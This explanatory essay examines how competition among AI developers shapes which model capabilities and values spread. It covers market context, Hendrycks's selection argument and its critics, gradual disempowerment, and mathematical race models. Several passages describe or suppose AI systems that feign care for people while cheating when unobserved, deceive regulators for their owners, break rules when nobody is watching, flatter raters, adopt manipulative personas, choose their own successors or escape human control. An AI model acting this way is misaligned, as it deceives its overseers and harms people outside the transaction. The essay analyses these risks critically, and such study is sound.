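# How competition among AI developers shapes which capabilities and values prevail

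## What competition acts on, and what it means for a trait to dominate

A frontier developer is a company or group that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Several exist in the United States and China. Their products do similar things, they recruit from the same pool of researchers, and they study each other's releases. Under these conditions, some model traits spread and others disappear, not necessarily as anyone planned. A trait may be a value or a capability, which is something a model can do, such as writing software or finding security flaws. A model's values are the stable preferences and priorities that show in its choices, such as how readily it agrees with a user, what it refuses, and how much risk it takes with somebody else's files. Using the word does not imply that the model has feelings or beliefs. Researchers disagree about which capabilities and values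 competition favours, how much control developers have over the outcome, and who benefits.

### Who competes, and for what

Four American companies led much of AI development in 2026: OpenAI (the GPT models behind ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini) and Meta (Muse). Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026) counts 44 major models from them in the year to 18 November, 12 of those in the last six weeks. The main Chinese developers are Moonshot (Kimi), Alibaba (Qwen), DeepSeek, Zhipu (GLM), Tencent and Baidu. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that at the end of November the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, while the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65.

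Many of the Chinese models are open-weight, meaning the developer publishes the trained parameters and anyone can run and modify them. But Alibaba sells its newest large model, Qwen4-Max, only through its own service, and the American company Thinking Machines publishes weights.

All of these developers want customers, who mostly pay by the token, a fragment of a word. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), which draws on the vendors' price lists, records that Anthropic cut the price of its top model on 9 November from $10 to $8 per million tokens read and from $50 to $40 per million written, and that OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra at the same prices eight days later. Alibaba charged $1.50 and $4.50. Chang (2026) observed in *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China’s trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown* that Chinese developers favour competing on price even as their models grow. The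 revenue at stake is large, with Anthropic taking in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.5 billion in the same months of 2025, according to Moran (2026) in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*.

They also need capital, because training and running models takes enormous numbers of chips. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November. It raised another $26 billion in a private sale to chip and cloud companies, including Google and Microsoft, and has promised to buy nearly $900 billion of computing, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). In its stock-market filing, Anthropic told investors that the cloud companies it depends on sell their own competing models, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports. Google is thus Anthropic's rival, supplier and shareholder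 at once, so "competition" here does not imply that the firms are fully independent of one another.

Developers also compete for staff and reputation. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, describes a race for talent, for the best models, or simply for the models with the best test scores. American developers have the advantage in competing for talent. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, puts pay at Chinese labs at roughly an eighth of the American level, and cites research that found that 87 of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at US institutions in 2019 were still at US institutions in 2025.

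The value of government favour is harder to measure. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude in certain offensive operations, according to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, which draws on reporting by Politico. Anthropic now lists investigations, selective enforcement and lost public contracts among the possible consequences of its public positions.

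### How a model is made, and where its values enter

Developers make a model in two broad stages. The first, pretraining, produces a base model, which learns grammar, facts and some skill at reasoning by predicting the next token across a vast body of text. Baidu published one, ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base, on 5 November. CafeF's *AI mở Trung Quốc đã đuổi kịp Mỹ chưa?* (2026) explains that this model has acquired knowledge but cannot yet serve as a chatbot because Baidu has not trained it to converse. Developers do that in the second stage, post-training, which turns the base model into an assistant with a particular manner and priorities. They show the model examples of good answers, have people or other models rate its attempts, and reward it for succeeding at tasks. Many developers also publish a model specification, which describes how the model should behave, and try to train the model to follow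 it.

Values can enter at every step. The pretraining text reflects the habits of the people who wrote it, and a developer can alter the mix. Tencent, for instance, removed material that teaches cyberattacks from the training data of its model Hy4. Raters bring their own tastes. Rewards may strengthen behavior that nobody asked for, such as going around a restriction to get a better result. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic described this worry to the news site Axios, according to Головне в Україні's *В OpenAI та Anthropic побоюються*. Businesses that build on the finished model add their own instructions, and with open-weight models they can retrain it.

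Qian cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that post-training used about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing power in early 2024 and would use 55% by late 2026, while pretraining's share fell from 67% to 7%. Computing power is a poor measure of influence on values, and the later figures are projections. Still, post-training, the stage that has grown, is where developers choose most deliberately. Their pretraining data largely overlaps, and Qian argues that Chinese and American labs learn from mostly the same Western internet.

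### Points at which a trait survives or disappears

Selection is the process by which people and training procedures keep and copy some traits of models or firms more than others, whether or not anyone intended it. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) compare training a single model to the growth of one organism, and the later choices of developers, consumers and regulators to the forces that determine which organisms survive and reproduce. They also distinguish selection from competition, since rivals can compete without adapting and a developer with no rivals would still select among versions of its own models.

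If a model readily said "I don't know", Hammond and colleagues would call that a disposition. But it depends on a capability, since a model that cannot tell what it knows from what it doesn't can only say the words at random.

Pretraining probably does little to teach a model to say "I don't know", because people who do not know an answer seldom publish a page about it. In post-training, much depends on the scoring rule. Suppose the developer sets questions with known answers and gives one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else. If the model's chance of being right is p, a guess earns p points on average and "I don't know" earns zero, so training strengthens guessing even where p is 0.05. If the developer also deducts k points for each wrong answer, a guess earns p − k(1 − p) on average, which is negative when p is below k/(1 + k). That threshold is one half if k is 1 and three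 quarters if k is 3. Two models with the same knowledge can therefore leave training with opposite habits because engineers picked different values of k, perhaps for convenience. Human raters can also encourage guessing, since a rater who cannot check an answer may well prefer the confident one.

The developer then decides whether to release the model. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in late September because it fell short at "staying within scope and authorization" and in how it reported its work to the user. The company released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months later. Candour towards the user, which is similar to the invented trait, was therefore among the grounds for dropping a model. OpenAI made that choice after a series of security incidents and under heavy scrutiny, so it is weak evidence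 of how release decisions are made in ordinary months. A trait can also persist in an unreleased model without any customer having chosen it. Axios reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic have unreleased models well ahead of their public ones.

Customers can choose only among the models that developers have trained and decided to release. A law firm has good reason to pay for a model that admits when it doesn't know, because an invented precedent can lose it a case. OpenAI seems to count on this. It advertised 95% fewer material hallucinations (confident falsehoods that matter to the task) per legal assignment than Claude Opus 5.5, though the figure, reported in Mint's *ChatGPT 6.2 Astra*, is OpenAI's own. A student with an essay due at midnight may prefer a model that always produces something. People also often choose a model for reasons unrelated to whether it admits ignorance. Raffi Krikorian,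 the chief technology officer of Mozilla, switched to Kimi K3 for many daily tasks within days of its launch because "it just seems snappier", according to AsiaOne's *Cheaper, open and intelligent* (2026). Benchmark makers can also influence which traits developers train for. Artificial Analysis recently added a score for how often a model hallucinates, which gives any developer who cares about rank a new reason to train its models to hold back when they are unsure.

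Developers copy what sells in rival models, sometimes through distillation, which means training their own model on the outputs of a stronger one. Tom's Hardware reports that many people believe Chinese labs owe much of their progress to distillation, though several of those labs deny it. The new model may pick up the stronger model's habits as well as its skills, but the habits are not always useful to it. For example, a weaker model could learn to say "I don't know" to questions the stronger model found hard, but still guess at questions that the stronger model could answer and it can't. A rival that doesn't want its model to say "I don't know" can also remove those answers from the data before training.

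Investors learn about a model's traits only through their effect on revenue. Anthropic's revenue grew 45% between the second and third quarters of 2026. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator thezvi calls this disappointing and blames it partly on customers' dislike of several Claude models, though he also mentions the season and a dispute over data retention. If a model that guesses less lost customers, investors would see it as slower revenue growth, and raising money for the next model would become more expensive. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised on the day of the listing that the company would "not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Employees of frontier developers told Axios that they fear their own managements will bend to such pressure.

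Regulators have so far intervened mainly over dangerous capabilities. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI limited its first preview of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the US government's request, so that officials could assess it. It also reports that Anthropic had earlier received a directive to restrict two models because of their skill at cyberattacks. Officials would probably care whether a model admits ignorance only where wrong answers break some other rule, for example in medicine.

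### Senses of "dominate"

A trait can dominate by being the most common among models, the most used, or the most influential on later models, and it can lead on one of these measures while lagging on the others.

Any count of models favors open-weight families, because anyone can publish a modified version. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, cites data from Hugging Face, a platform where developers share such models. Chinese models took 41% of downloads there in the past year, and in March Alibaba's had more user-made variants than Google's and Meta's combined. A trait of Alibaba's Qwen models would be very common by this measure, but that doesn't show that most people encounter it. A downloaded model may serve a million people or go unused, and download counts leave out the closed models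 of OpenAI and Anthropic. Measuring use means counting people served or tokens processed. Revenue is only a rough proxy, because it gives extra weight to expensive products.

Influence is different again, because a model with few users may shape many later models. As Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside noted in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), developers build each generation on their most successful models, while rivals imitate them. The extreme case is an unreleased model that helps to build its successor. Anthropic warned in its IPO filing that models could pass on flaws in this way that would be "difficult to detect or remediate", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. If one such model stopped producing the answer "I don't know", a survey of the models now on sale would not reveal the change for some time.

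### Owners, users and everyone else

Whether it is good for a trait to dominate depends on whose interest we consider. Owner interest is what benefits the people who control the developer, user interest is what benefits the people who use the model, and collective interest is what benefits everyone affected, including people who are neither owners nor users.

The interests of the user, the developer and third parties sometimes align. If a lawyer asks for a precedent and the model answers that it cannot find one, rather than inventing one, the lawyer avoids embarrassment in court, the developer keeps a customer, and the judge and the opposing side do not lose days over a fake case. These interests conflict when a shopkeeper asks for five hundred glowing reviews from invented customers. The shopkeeper wants the reviews cheap, a developer that bills by the token earns more the longer they are,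 and shoppers and honest competitors would be better off if the model refused. Competition can lower the shopkeeper's bill. OpenAI, for example, advertises in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that its new models need fewer output tokens for demanding tasks. Competition does much less for the shoppers, who are not party to the sale, and a developer whose model refuses may lose the shopkeeper to one whose model complies.

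Economists call the shoppers' loss an externality, a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on people other than the one who decides. It can be a benefit, as when a developer publishes a safety technique and rivals use it for free. The potential harms from frontier AI are far larger than those from fake reviews. Anthropic wrote in its filing of possible "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and CBS News remarks that the value of such companies depends on the continued spread of the technology. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the company gave little space to the risks for everybody else. A prospectus exists to inform investors, which partly explains the imbalance. The filing also illustrates how harm to outsiders can affect a company's owners, since Anthropic told investors that a failure to manage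 safety could damage its brand, business and results. Harm stays external when no lawsuit, regulator or departing customer makes the company bear it.

Four expectations about what competition does to capabilities and values run through the debate, and each could hold for some traits and fail for others:

1. Competition weeds out restraint: a developer that gives up speed or sales for the sake of caution loses ground to those that do not.
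2. Customers discipline developers: people leave models that serve them badly, so developers have to build what users want.
3. Developers' intentions decide: a model turns out largely as the people who train it mean it to, and companies with different aims build different models.
4. Shared methods and data decide, whatever anyone intends: developers who train on the same internet with the same techniques end up with similar models.

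## The argument from natural selection and its critics

The expectation that competition weeds out restraint has a general version that borrows from biology. Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argued that the process that shaped animals will also shape AI systems, and that the most influential systems will probably be selfish as a result. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. He writes mainly about future AI agents, systems that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. His argument has four steps:

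1. AI systems vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some spread more than others. That is enough for evolution by natural selection.
2. Competition among companies and among militaries makes the selection strong, because an organisation that passes over the most effective system loses to one that adopts it.
3. Natural selection tends to favour selfish traits.
4. So the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish. Some developers may build altruistic systems, but others will build less altruistic ones that outcompete them.

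Hendrycks illustrates this with the instructions that companies might give their agents. One company tells its agent never to break the law, and a rival tells its agent not to get caught breaking the law. The rival's agent can do everything the law-abiding one can, and occasionally something profitable but illegal. It performs better, so more companies want one like it. He also expects supervision to lapse for ordinary reasons. A firm whose AI has produced good advertisements for a year stops checking them, then stops giving detailed instructions, and eventually gives the system access to a bank account.

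Hendrycks uses "selfish" in a technical sense. A system is selfish if its behaviour tends to spread its own information, often to the detriment of others, and altruistic if it helps others to spread to its own detriment. It need not intend either. The lancet liver fluke, for example, spreads by making an ant climb a blade of grass, where a cow will eat them both. Hendrycks counts an AI as selfish if it takes over a task and leaves a person jobless, even if it has no idea what a person is. He also counts an AI that helps engineers build a more capable successor that people understand less well, and one that is generous to other AI systems but not to humans. On this definition a spell-checker that puts a proofreader out of work is selfish, so a world full of selfish AI need not be a catastrophe. To conclude that it would be, Hendrycks needs further premises about capable agents and loss of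 control.

### The conditions for natural selection

The biologist Richard Lewontin formulated the three conditions in the opening step, and none of them mentions genes. Hendrycks's example outside biology is the web browser. Chrome had features that people liked, its market share grew, and Microsoft eventually replaced Internet Explorer with a browser built on the same technology as Chrome.

AI models obviously differ from one another, and some spread much further than others, but it is less obvious that they inherit traits. According to *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, the learning algorithms on personal devices are not Darwinian because they vary but do not reproduce. People could change that by copying a parent's algorithms onto their child's device. Hendrycks seems right to reply that selection needs only a resemblance between successive versions.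 Developers who train a model from scratch still reuse the architectures, data and training environments that worked last time, and researchers can trace descent directly among open-weight models.

He also appeals to the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970. Let z be how much of a trait a system has, w the number of copies or imitations it leaves, and Δz the difference between a system and its successors. Then:

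change in average z = [Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz)] / average w

The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive when systems with more of the trait leave more copies. The other term averages the change in the trait between a system and its successors. In AI development the trait changes a lot at this step, because developers retrain each new model with particular behaviour in mind. The equation contains no biology, as Hendrycks points out, so it holds for language models as well as for animals. But it would also hold if a single committee chose every feature of the machines. So although AI systems meet the conditions for selection, that fact is little help in predicting which traits will spread.

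Hendrycks's evidence that competition already selects against safety comes from the history of AI methods. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that engineers could inspect. AlphaZero later taught itself chess by playing against itself, and nobody could tell from its code why it chose a move. Large language models acquired abilities that their makers had neither planned nor predicted. At each step, developers gave up some understanding in exchange for performance. But Deep Blue's methods could not produce a system that writes essays, so even a developer without rivals would probably have switched. An opaque chess program also still does what its owner wants. The history supports the claim that developers choose performance over transparency when the two conflict, but not the stronger claim that they will accept systems that work against them.

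For the harder case, Hendrycks imagines a war in which commanders estimate a 10% chance of losing control of their AI weapons if they give them more autonomy, but are certain they will be defeated if the enemy does so and they don't. They may rationally take the risk. Race models express this kind of reasoning mathematically, and their results depend heavily on the numbers used.

### Selfish genes and selfish motives

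Altruism is also common in nature. Vampire bats regurgitate blood for companions that have failed to feed, and sterile worker ants spend their lives caring for other ants' offspring. Hendrycks argues that most of the mechanisms that produce such behaviour would not protect people from AI. Reciprocity works only while each side has something to offer, and he expects people to have little to offer systems far more capable than they are. Kin selection favours helping those who carry similar information, so it would make AI systems partial to each other. Group selection would favour groups of AI systems that excluded people once such groups did better without them.

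Experiments with robots show that selection among machines can produce altruism. Floreano and Keller (2010), in *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection*, reviewed studies in which simple neural networks controlled robots and mutated at random. Within a few hundred generations, the robots evolved predator and prey strategies, cooperation and "even altruism". This only partly answers Hendrycks's argument linking selection to selfishness, because he accepts that AI systems may help each other and worries about how they will treat people.

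A more damaging objection concerns the word "altruism". A mother who gets up at night for her baby has an altruistic motive, but in the evolutionary sense her behaviour is selfish, because the baby carries her genes. Conversely, a babysitter who works only for the money has a selfish motive but helps somebody else's genes survive. If people like AI systems that care about their users, and copy those systems more than others, then caring spreads the system's own information, which makes it selfish by Hendrycks's definition. Selection for selfishness in his sense is therefore compatible with selection for kindness. Hendrycks conflates the two senses of selfishness when he writes that selfish agents "will have no motivation to cooperate with humans", which does not follow from the evolutionary definition.

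An obvious way to repair the argument is to say that a system that only pretends to care about people will be copied just as often as one that does, and can cheat whenever cheating is to its advantage. Hendrycks gives good examples of this. Volkswagen fitted cars with software that cut emissions during official tests and let them rise on the road. Human societies have punished aggression for thousands of generations without breeding it out, partly because aggressive people restrain themselves when they expect to be caught. But an AI system must be quite sophisticated to recognise when people are watching and wait until they stop, and developers may be able to weed out selfish motives before any system can do that. Pretending may also give a system fewer extra options than it seems to, since a system that does care about people can still break a rule when enough is at stake. The outcome therefore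 depends on how well developers and customers can tell real concern from an imitation, which evolutionary theory does not establish.

### Wolves and dogs

In *The Selfish Machine?* (2024), the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich dispute the analogy with nature. They accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. They use the "Darwinian space" of the philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith, which places cases of evolution along dimensions such as how faithfully things replicate and how smoothly fitness changes with small changes in a trait. Paradigm cases of natural selection sit in one corner, and the further a case lies from that corner, the less one can infer about it from animals. Computer viruses are a marginal case, because the most infectious ones survive but programmers design them and they often don't mutate. Empires are also marginal,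 because they conquer their neighbours but have no offspring.

For AI, the two philosophers think the most important dimension is whether selection is blind or guided. In *The Selfish Machine*, an essay about the paper, Boudry (2025) compares AI systems to dogs. Dogs vary, inherit traits and reproduce at different rates, so they meet Lewontin's conditions just as wolves do. Yet most dogs are friendly, because people decide which ones breed and put down the ones that bite. Biologists call an animal domesticated if humans control its reproduction, and by that test, Boudry argues, AI systems are thoroughly domesticated. GPT-5, for example, exists because people at OpenAI decided to build it, not because GPT-4 outcompeted other models and reproduced.

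Hendrycks's argument shifts between two meanings of "natural selection". His opening step needs a meaning broad enough to cover engineers who choose what to copy. But to infer selfishness, he relies on lions that kill other males' cubs and cuckoos that leave their eggs in other birds' nests, where no one chooses what is copied. If the term keeps its broad meaning throughout, these examples no longer support the inference.

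Hendrycks anticipated something like this objection in an appendix. He wrote that the distinction between natural and artificial selection is of little use here because the people nominally in charge choose whatever keeps them competitive, and a developer who refuses to do so is replaced by one who doesn't. On this view, almost all commercial AI development already proceeds by natural selection. He is right that competitive pressure gives developers less freedom, but they still look ahead, and no company becomes more competitive by using an agent that works against it. Boudry makes the same point about rival states, which may want killer robots but not ones that kill their makers.

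Domestication protects the public less than it protects the owner. Boudry quotes Darwin's remark that "Man selects only for his own good". Some breeders wanted aggressive dogs and got them. An agent that deceives a regulator on its company's behalf is tame from the company's point of view, but people outside the company are harmed. Guided selection therefore rules out the kind of selfishness in which a system turns on its owner, but not the kind in which it serves its owner by harming other people. Boudry expects customers to insist on safe products, as air passengers did, but that is a claim about particular markets rather than about evolution.

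Breeders also get traits they never chose. *The concepts of "domestication" and "artificial selection"* explains that Darwin gave a large role in the history of domestication to "unconscious selection", a slow process without a goal, and thought natural selection inevitably continued on the farm. AI developers can also select for traits unintentionally. Hendrycks observes that rewarding answers that human raters believe to be true also rewards answers that agree with the raters' mistakes, which may produce a model that tells people what they want to hear. Removing the trait after release may be difficult if businesses have come to depend on the system.

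### When AI systems choose what to copy

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent systems could put human societies in grave danger if they "go feral", reproducing and competing without human supervision. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry discusses a paper by AI researchers who make nearly the same distinction. They call it a breeder scenario when people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, and an ecosystem scenario when selection arises in an open environment that nobody controls. Much current work fits the breeder scenario, including methods that repeatedly vary and select a model's instructions or the whole model.

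Hendrycks expects AI systems to gradually take over more of the work of developing other AI systems. People would then have less influence over the next generation, and the systems with the loosest constraints would change fastest and drift furthest from their original design. He adds that the pace of evolution depends on how quickly generations pass. A human generation takes decades, while software could in principle go through many generations in a few minutes.

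There are many stages between selection by people, as in dog breeding, and natural selection. A model might suggest training examples that engineers approve, grade its successor's answers against a standard that people wrote, or decide by itself which version to keep. People give up the choice only in the last case, and even then selection need not be blind, because an AI system that picks its successor can look ahead as a breeder does, perhaps further. The result then depends on the system's goals. If it applies its developer's standards faithfully, the developer still guides selection indirectly. If its standards are slightly wrong, it may select for the error repeatedly, which resembles Anthropic's warning to investors about flaws that pass from a model to its successor. The blind competition that Hendrycks describes by analogy with nature would require many systems that copy themselves,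 compete for computing power or money, and answer to no common authority.

### Gradual disempowerment

Competition could also harm people without making any AI system selfish. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how humanity might lose its influence even if every system does what it is told. In this account, competition removes the firms and governments that keep relying on people when machines do the work better and more cheaply.

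Kulveit and colleagues start from the observation that institutions serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or buying from someone else, and partly because institutions need people. For over a century, about 60% of American GDP has gone to labour, and consumer spending is around 70% of GDP, so businesses depend on people both to make things and to buy them. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, as well as officials, who might refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues think the second reason matters more than it appears, because no one has yet seen a society without it.

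If AI systems replace workers, most people no longer earn wages, and producers have less reason to make what people want. A government funded by taxes from AI companies has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Automation can also reinforce itself. People who expect a machine to take over an occupation stop training for it, which makes the machine more necessary, and companies that profit from automation can spend the proceeds on lobbying against limits. Firms and states that resist automation fall behind their competitors.

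Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but have less and less say in what the economy produces. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford land, energy and eventually food, because AI systems put those resources to more profitable use. The owners of AI companies might do well for a time, but Kulveit and colleagues do not assume they would stay in charge, since AI labour may be too fast and complex for anyone to oversee.

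Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument to culture with a more concrete example. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a volatile, manipulative persona called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Models from other companies, including Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, now adopt a similar manner after a few lines of prompting. The trait spread between rival developers although none of them wanted it. But developers noticed, and they now usually adjust their products to keep Sydney from appearing, so the example supports Boudry's comparison of developers to breeders as much as it supports Kulveit and colleagues' argument.

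An economist would first reply that earlier machines also replaced workers, who found other and usually better work. Kulveit and colleagues answer that those machines took over narrow tasks, whereas AI may eventually do nearly all cognitive work better than people, including any new work that appears. Their conclusion depends on AI's advantage being this broad, because if people keep an advantage in enough paid occupations, institutions will continue to need them.

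People might also live on shares or public payments instead of wages. The authors reply that citizens who depend on the state for payments have less influence over it than citizens whose taxes support it. They point to "rentier states", which live on oil revenue and tend to be less responsive to their populations. There are exceptions, such as Norway, which grew rich on oil and remained a democracy, so institutions that exist before the money arrives may well survive it. Against relying on shares, they cite the English landed aristocracy, which held most of the wealth when the industrial revolution began but lost its position to entrepreneurs. This shows that owning the old kind of capital does not guarantee power, but because the entrepreneurs were also human, it is weaker evidence that people in general would lose out to machines they own.

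Voters and governments could notice and intervene. Kulveit and colleagues propose taxes on AI revenue, mandatory human oversight of critical decisions and limits on what AI systems may own. They expect such measures to work poorly unless most countries adopt them, because a country that forgoes the economic gains falls behind those that don't. That seems plausible for costly rules, but less clear for a tax that leaves AI in use and changes only who receives the income.

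*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including this one, for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption. A long interruption would give institutions time to adapt and might leave people with work that machines cannot do. But it would not refute the claim that institutions treat people better when they need them, which is the part of the argument with the most historical support.

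### Direction, strength and speed

Whether any of these pressures prevails depends on numbers that conceptual arguments do not provide. Suppose that half of all AI agents break a rule when nobody is looking, and that firms make 11 copies of each of these agents for every 9 copies of an agent that follows the rule. If the copies are exact, the rule-breakers' share rises from 50% to 55% in one round and approaches 100% over many rounds. Now suppose that developers retrain the copies in each round and remove the habit from one in ten rule-breakers. The share falls to 49.5% in the first round and eventually settles at 45%. In the Price equation, copying adds 5 percentage points in the first round and retraining subtracts 5.5. If retraining removes the habit from more than two in eleven rule-breakers, the habit eventually disappears. If the agents get better at hiding the habit and retraining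 removes it from only one in twenty, the share settles at 72.5%.

Hendrycks and Boudry could both accept this arithmetic. Hendrycks expects the advantage in copying to be large and the cure rate to fall as systems learn to conceal what they do. Boudry expects firms to see little advantage in such agents. Hendrycks concludes that the intensity of selection is the open question, and says it will be high if AI systems adapt quickly, exist in many varieties and face intense competition. Researchers have to measure those conditions and how often systems are revised, since an advantage of 11 to 9 compounds much faster with a thousand automated revisions a day than with three product releases a year.

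Gradual disempowerment is even harder to time. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which wages rise for a while as automation spreads, then collapse before it is complete, so years of rising pay would be consistent with both their account and an optimistic one. They also quote the researcher Andrew Critch, who estimates a 50% chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AI and dies out as a result, with most of that risk falling between 2030 and 2040. An argument about incentives can give a reason to take such an outcome seriously, but it doesn't establish the percentage or the dates.

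## Mathematical models of racing

In Hendrycks's example, commanders risk losing control of their weapons only because the enemy has such weapons too. Developers in a race model face a similar choice. Each decides how much safety to give up for a better chance of finishing first, and the modeller looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer can gain by changing only its own. Such models can indicate how strong competitive pressure must be before developers abandon caution, and which changes would reduce that pressure.

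### A race between teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The probability of disaster is then 1 minus the winner's safety level, regardless of the other teams' precautions.

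A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The leader chooses safety s. If the follower stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability s, so the follower can expect s(1 − e). The follower can also overtake by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. It then succeeds with roughly that probability, so overtaking is worth about s − Δ. The follower therefore stays behind as long as

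s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader wants to win as safely as it can, so it chooses a safety level of Δ/e, its lead divided by enmity, capped at 1. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.4, safety rises to 0.5 and the chance of disaster falls to 50%. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula and apply it to any number of teams, with Δ as the gap between the best two.

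The more capable team wins this race, as it would have if both teams had chosen complete safety (s = 1), so the enormous risk they run does not change the order in which they finish. An agreement to choose complete safety would leave neither team worse off, but it would not hold without enforcement. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.4, the follower's expected payoff is 0.6 if it keeps the agreement and almost 0.8 if it breaks it.

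In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the risk is always lowest when teams know nothing about capabilities, but more information does not always add danger, although the paper is best known for the surprising claim that it does. The model draws each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and the paper compares three cases: no team knows any capability, including its own; each team knows only its own; and every team knows all of them. With two teams, enmity of 1 and μ = 2, the risks in these cases are 0%, 33% and 42%. With enmity of 0.5 and μ = 0.5, they are 50%, 78% and 67%, so teams that know their own capability become safer when they also learn about their rivals. A weak team that knows only its own capability cuts corners in case its rivals are stronger, whereas one that can see it has a clear lead can be more careful.

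The effect of adding teams also depends on what teams know about each other's capabilities and their own. Extra teams raise the risk if every team knows all the capabilities or if no team knows any, even its own. If each team knows only its own capability, extra teams can raise or lower the risk. At an enmity of 0.5 and μ = 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56% to 72%. At μ = 5, where skill matters much more than corner-cutting, the same change lowers the risk from 3.0% to 1.3%, because only weak teams cut corners and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

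### A race with a shared hazard

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses once, and the model doesn't include the passage of time. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, adds time and computing power. The model covers a "takeoff period" that runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. It chooses the share x that goes to capability research, while safety stays at 5% and customers get the rest. At full speed, x is 50%, which leaves 45% for customers.

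The arrival date T, in months, follows from the research share:

e^(γT) = 1 + (x₀/x)^ε × (e^(γT₀) − 1)

Here x₀ is the full-speed share, 50%, and T₀ is the length of the takeoff period at that share, 18 months. The exponent ε is ½, so four times the computing power only doubles the pace of research. Computing power doubles every six months, so research capacity doubles every year, and its monthly growth rate γ is (ln 2)/12.

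If a developer halves its research share to 25%, (x₀/x)^ε is √2, or 1.414, and e^(γT₀) is 2 to the power 1.5, or 2.828. The right-hand side is 1 + 1.414 × 1.828 = 3.586. Research capacity must grow by a factor of 3.586 before the developer arrives, which takes 22.1 months. Halving the research share delays arrival by only about four months, partly because returns diminish and partly because a slower developer does its later research with more chips.

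Delay can reduce danger because it gives safety researchers more time. The hazard is the rate per month at which a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. By catastrophe, Gan mainly means a loss of control over models that pursue goals their developers did not intend. The hazard comes both from using a model of a given capability and from training a stronger one whose properties nobody knows yet. Safety knowledge reduces the hazard from both sources. A year of safety research at the 5% share multiplies the hazard at every later level of capability by 0.36. But a slower developer also spends more months at each level, so delay helps only if the extra knowledge outweighs the extra exposure. If the hazard summed over the whole period is H, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

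Developers race for two reasons in this model, one of which is a contest for commercial leadership. Each month of head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by e^0.075, so a year multiplies them by about 2.5. A developer a year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other wins the contest 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three are level.

The other is what Gan calls the hazard externality. A catastrophe at any developer destroys the value of all of them, but a developer that speeds up considers only the danger to its own business. With three equal developers, it counts a third of the harm its haste does to the industry. It ignores the harm to everyone outside the industry.

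Suppose a developer is deciding whether to arrive a month later. The delay would lower its expected value by 0.25% because of discounting at 3% a year, and by another 2.5% because it would be less likely to win the prize, for a total of 2.75%. Since the developer counts only a third of the hazard, it accepts the delay only if the month would reduce H by at least three times that loss, or about 0.083.

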